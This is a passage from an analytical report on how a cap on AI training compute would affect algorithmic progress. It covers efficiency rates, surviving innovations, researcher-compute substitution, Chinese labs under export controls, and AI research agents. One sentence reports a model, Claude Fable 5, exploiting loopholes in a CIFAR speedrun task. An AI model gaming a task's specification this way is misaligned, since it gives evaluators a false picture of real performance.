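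Small runs can also replace some large ones. Porian's group recovered the Chinchilla rule with about 1/300 of the compute DeepMind used for its sweep, and the NanoGPT contestants found a useful optimiser on eight GPUs. If large runs were illegal, researchers would have a strong incentive to learn more from small ones.

### Reasons to expect it to slow

Some questions can be answered only by training large models. MiniMax's hybrids of linear and ordinary attention looked fine until they were scaled up, and Muon became unstable only at the size of Kimi K2. A lab that never trains large models doesn't need to solve those problems, but it also can't find methods that help only at large scale.

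The more serious loss would be the supply of base models. Nearly all the reasoning work that used little compute started from models that large companies had trained. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a company could still train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that TinyZero started from, which took 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, but not the 32-billion-parameter one that s1 and DAPO started from, which took ten times as much.

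Models trained before a cap would still exist. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and nobody can recall those already downloaded. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 and R1-Zero, which used 2.6 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, would fit under the limit for post-training, though sixteen GPUs would need more than a year to run it. Small labs could therefore work on reasoning for years after a cap, but only with the base models that existed when it began.

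They would also have no large labs to show them which approaches work, as OpenAI and DeepSeek did for reasoning models.

### How long a cap would hold

The argument for banning research relies on compute needs falling threefold each year. Forethought thinks this rate is too high for a world with a cap, because many past gains grew only as training runs grew. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, it compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at the compute budgets developers used with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the constant budget, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

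Even that slower rate comes mostly from the Transformer. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is a factor of about 60, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else over eight years, or 13% a year. These figures cover only architecture and training methods, not the improvements in data and post-training.

The largest training runs of 2026 use about 10²⁷ FLOP. The following table shows how long it would take, at different rates of efficiency improvement, for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to match a run of that size using today's methods.

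| Gain per year | Basis | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess, including data and post-training | 3 |
| 3 | The usual estimate, used in the draft treaty | 6 |
| 1.9 | Forethought's figure for a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP | 11 |
| 1.5 | Estimate for small training runs | 17 |

The last rate comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). They interpret Gundlach's work as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. Patel and Han's small experiments, which included better data, gave 1.57-fold a year, similar to the small-scale rate.

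Forethought concludes that a firm limit on training runs would work better than its supporters assumed, and that there is therefore less need to ban research. But it also acknowledges that if each level of compute has its own set of useful methods, the number researchers found at one level is weak evidence of how many exist at another.

That doubt applies to the draft treaty, because the constant-budget estimate is for 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed limit. Hardly anyone could train at 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP before 2020, and the leading companies soon moved on to larger runs, so there may be methods for this range that nobody has looked for. A cap would give researchers decades to look. The slower rates also count only gains at a constant budget, so one discovery as large as the Transformer could eliminate most of the delay a cap was supposed to provide.

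### What would survive a cap of 10²¹ FLOP

If a much stricter law had limited the experiments behind each innovation to 10²¹ FLOP in total, about four days on eight H100s, 18 of Barnett's 36 innovations would have stayed within the limit. But nearly half of those 18 are mathematically equivalent methods, which save no training FLOP.

A count of the surviving innovations also doesn't measure how useful they would be to someone who can train only small models. The curves and formulas from earlier sections give an estimate for the three largest measured gains in pre-training. The sizing figures use the corrected Chinchilla constants, and the figures for experts use the Ant Group formula.

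| Change | Published compute (FLOP) | Survives? | Gain at 10²¹ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Yes | 410 | 730 |
| Dense model to mixture of experts | 8 × 10¹⁸ for the key 2017 run | Yes | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| Kaplan's sizing rule to Chinchilla's | 1.05 × 10²³ | No | 1.4 | 8 |
| All three | | | 3,400 | 66,000 |

The law would have prevented half the innovations but less than 5% of this combined gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The only blocked change that contributes to the gain is the Chinchilla rule, which hardly matters for models this small. Porian's experiments, which used 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, show that a lab could also have found the rule within the limit.

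The larger loss comes from using good methods in small runs. At 10²¹ FLOP, the three changes together give about a twentieth of the gain they give at 10²⁴. Both totals assume that the gains multiply, and both are relative to LSTMs far larger than any that researchers have trained, so their ratio is more informative than either total. The Transformer probably belongs in the table, because its inventors could have used 25 times the published compute and stayed within the limit.

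Data selection is harder to classify. DataComp-LM used far more compute in total than the limit allows, but a small lab could have found the same filter with much smaller tests, and better data helps small models too.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 used at least 26 times the limit of 10²¹ FLOP. GRPO's first large test used less than 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is within the limit, but training its base model took more than twenty times the limit. Nobody has measured how much this kind of reinforcement learning improves a base model trained with only 10²¹ FLOP. Such a model might solve too few problems for the reinforcement learning to start.

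### Whether researchers can replace compute

A lab with less compute could still make progress if careful thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Researchers and compute can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other if σ is below 1.

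*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute per employee rose much faster than the ratio of wages to compute prices, which gives σ = 2.58.

They then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments the company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This gives σ = −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

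We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The second model therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

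Under the second model, capping every lab might do little damage to research if what matters is how close experiments are in size to a lab's largest model. A lab that shrinks both by the same factor can run as many experiments of that relative size as before. A cap would hurt a single lab much more if it had to compete with uncapped ones.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula for the pace of progress Y, given compute K and research labour L:

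Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Today's pace, compute and labour all equal 1. Forethought asks how fast progress could become with unlimited AI researchers and no new chips. The table's last column gives the formula's result for the opposite case, with the same researchers but a thousandth of the compute.

| σ | ρ | Fastest pace with unlimited researchers | Pace with a thousandth of the compute |
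|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | No limit | 3% |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | No limit | 33% |

Estimates from other industries mostly lie in the top three rows. Forethought thinks AI research belongs between the third and fourth, because researchers can design better experiments, stop bad ones early and work on smaller models. Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve, so when efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many on the same chips with models of the same ability. Forethought adds that the number of experiments the world could run at the size of its largest models has fallen over the past decade, and that progress didn't slow.

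Even the favourable fourth row implies that a year's progress would take about thirty years. But economists fit this formula to cases where the ratio of the two inputs changes by about a factor of two, far less than a thousandfold cut. The equal weights are also an assumption. So the table is better evidence of how much the result depends on σ than of what a cap would do.

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland proposed a thought experiment about a "slow corporation", which has the same total compute as a leading lab but far fewer researchers and much less time. Most people expect it to discover much less, which suggests that labour matters and that a huge number of fast AI researchers would therefore speed up progress. A company under a compute cap is in the opposite position, with plenty of people and time but few chips. It could also do badly, because research may need both labour and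 compute.

### Chinese labs under export controls

American export controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to buy the best AI chips, and this is the closest thing to a real test of how labs do with less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers three ways such companies could make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

Labs with less compute could invent better methods, but companies with more compute can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Smaller labs could also copy published or leaked ideas, though their rivals can copy from them too. They could also train on the outputs of stronger models, which Epoch AI thinks might reduce the compute they need several-fold. Anthropic has accused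 DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that these three approaches together probably don't close a tenfold gap in compute.

Chinese models have nevertheless stayed fairly close. In December 2026 the best open models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. One would expect roughly that lag if both sides had equally good methods. Training compute grows about fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so a company with a tenth of the compute would be about eleven months behind. The lag is therefore little evidence that scarcity made Chinese researchers more inventive, though it shows that they kept up with the methods of better-equipped rivals.

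The comparison is weaker evidence about a world where every lab is small. DeepSeek had thousands of GPUs, some companies could rent or smuggle more GPUs, and all of them could study American products. A treaty would restrict the leaders as well as the followers that export controls already restrict, so nobody would have a stronger model to copy.

### AI systems as researchers

If thinking can replace compute, AI could give a small lab far more thinking. As of late 2026, AI systems already do much of the routine research work. GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction, though it limits this claim to incremental work between major changes of approach.

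Open-ended research remains harder for AI systems. In July 2026, researchers reported that the AI agents they tested could do the engineering of AI research but struggled with critical parts of the research process. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in the same ways in a second test. Cunningham and colleagues cite other work that found weaknesses in execution and in research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth testing.

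A lab with few chips would most need good taste in choosing experiments, because it has the compute for only a few failed ones. AI systems are stronger at tasks where a program can score each attempt. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one A100 as fast as possible. According to its title, Claude Fable 5 led both in the contest and in exploiting loopholes in the task.

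For now, automated researchers would help small labs tune, program and repeat known methods more than they would help them find the next Transformer. This could change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to accelerate with no growth in compute or staff, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9%, and rising.

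The 15% figure assumes that efficiency improves threefold a year while research effort also triples. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year for the same growth in effort, as the small-scale estimate suggests, the requirement rises to about 42%. This adjustment is crude, because the calculation also assumes that algorithms and compute improve models in the same way at every scale. But it suggests that AI researchers would find it harder to start an accelerating process under a cap than in today's large labs.

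AI researchers need chips as well. Stored at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 of the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on sixteen H100s, so a lab that ran its own copy would have less than half its memory left for experiments. The lab could instead use a model in a large data centre over the internet, since the draft treaty allows companies to keep running existing models in monitored facilities.

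Scher and colleagues considered this acceptable in August 2025, when existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to AI research. They warn that checking what a model is being used for is much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. If governments adopted the limits only after models had become good at AI research, they would also have to control how people use those models.
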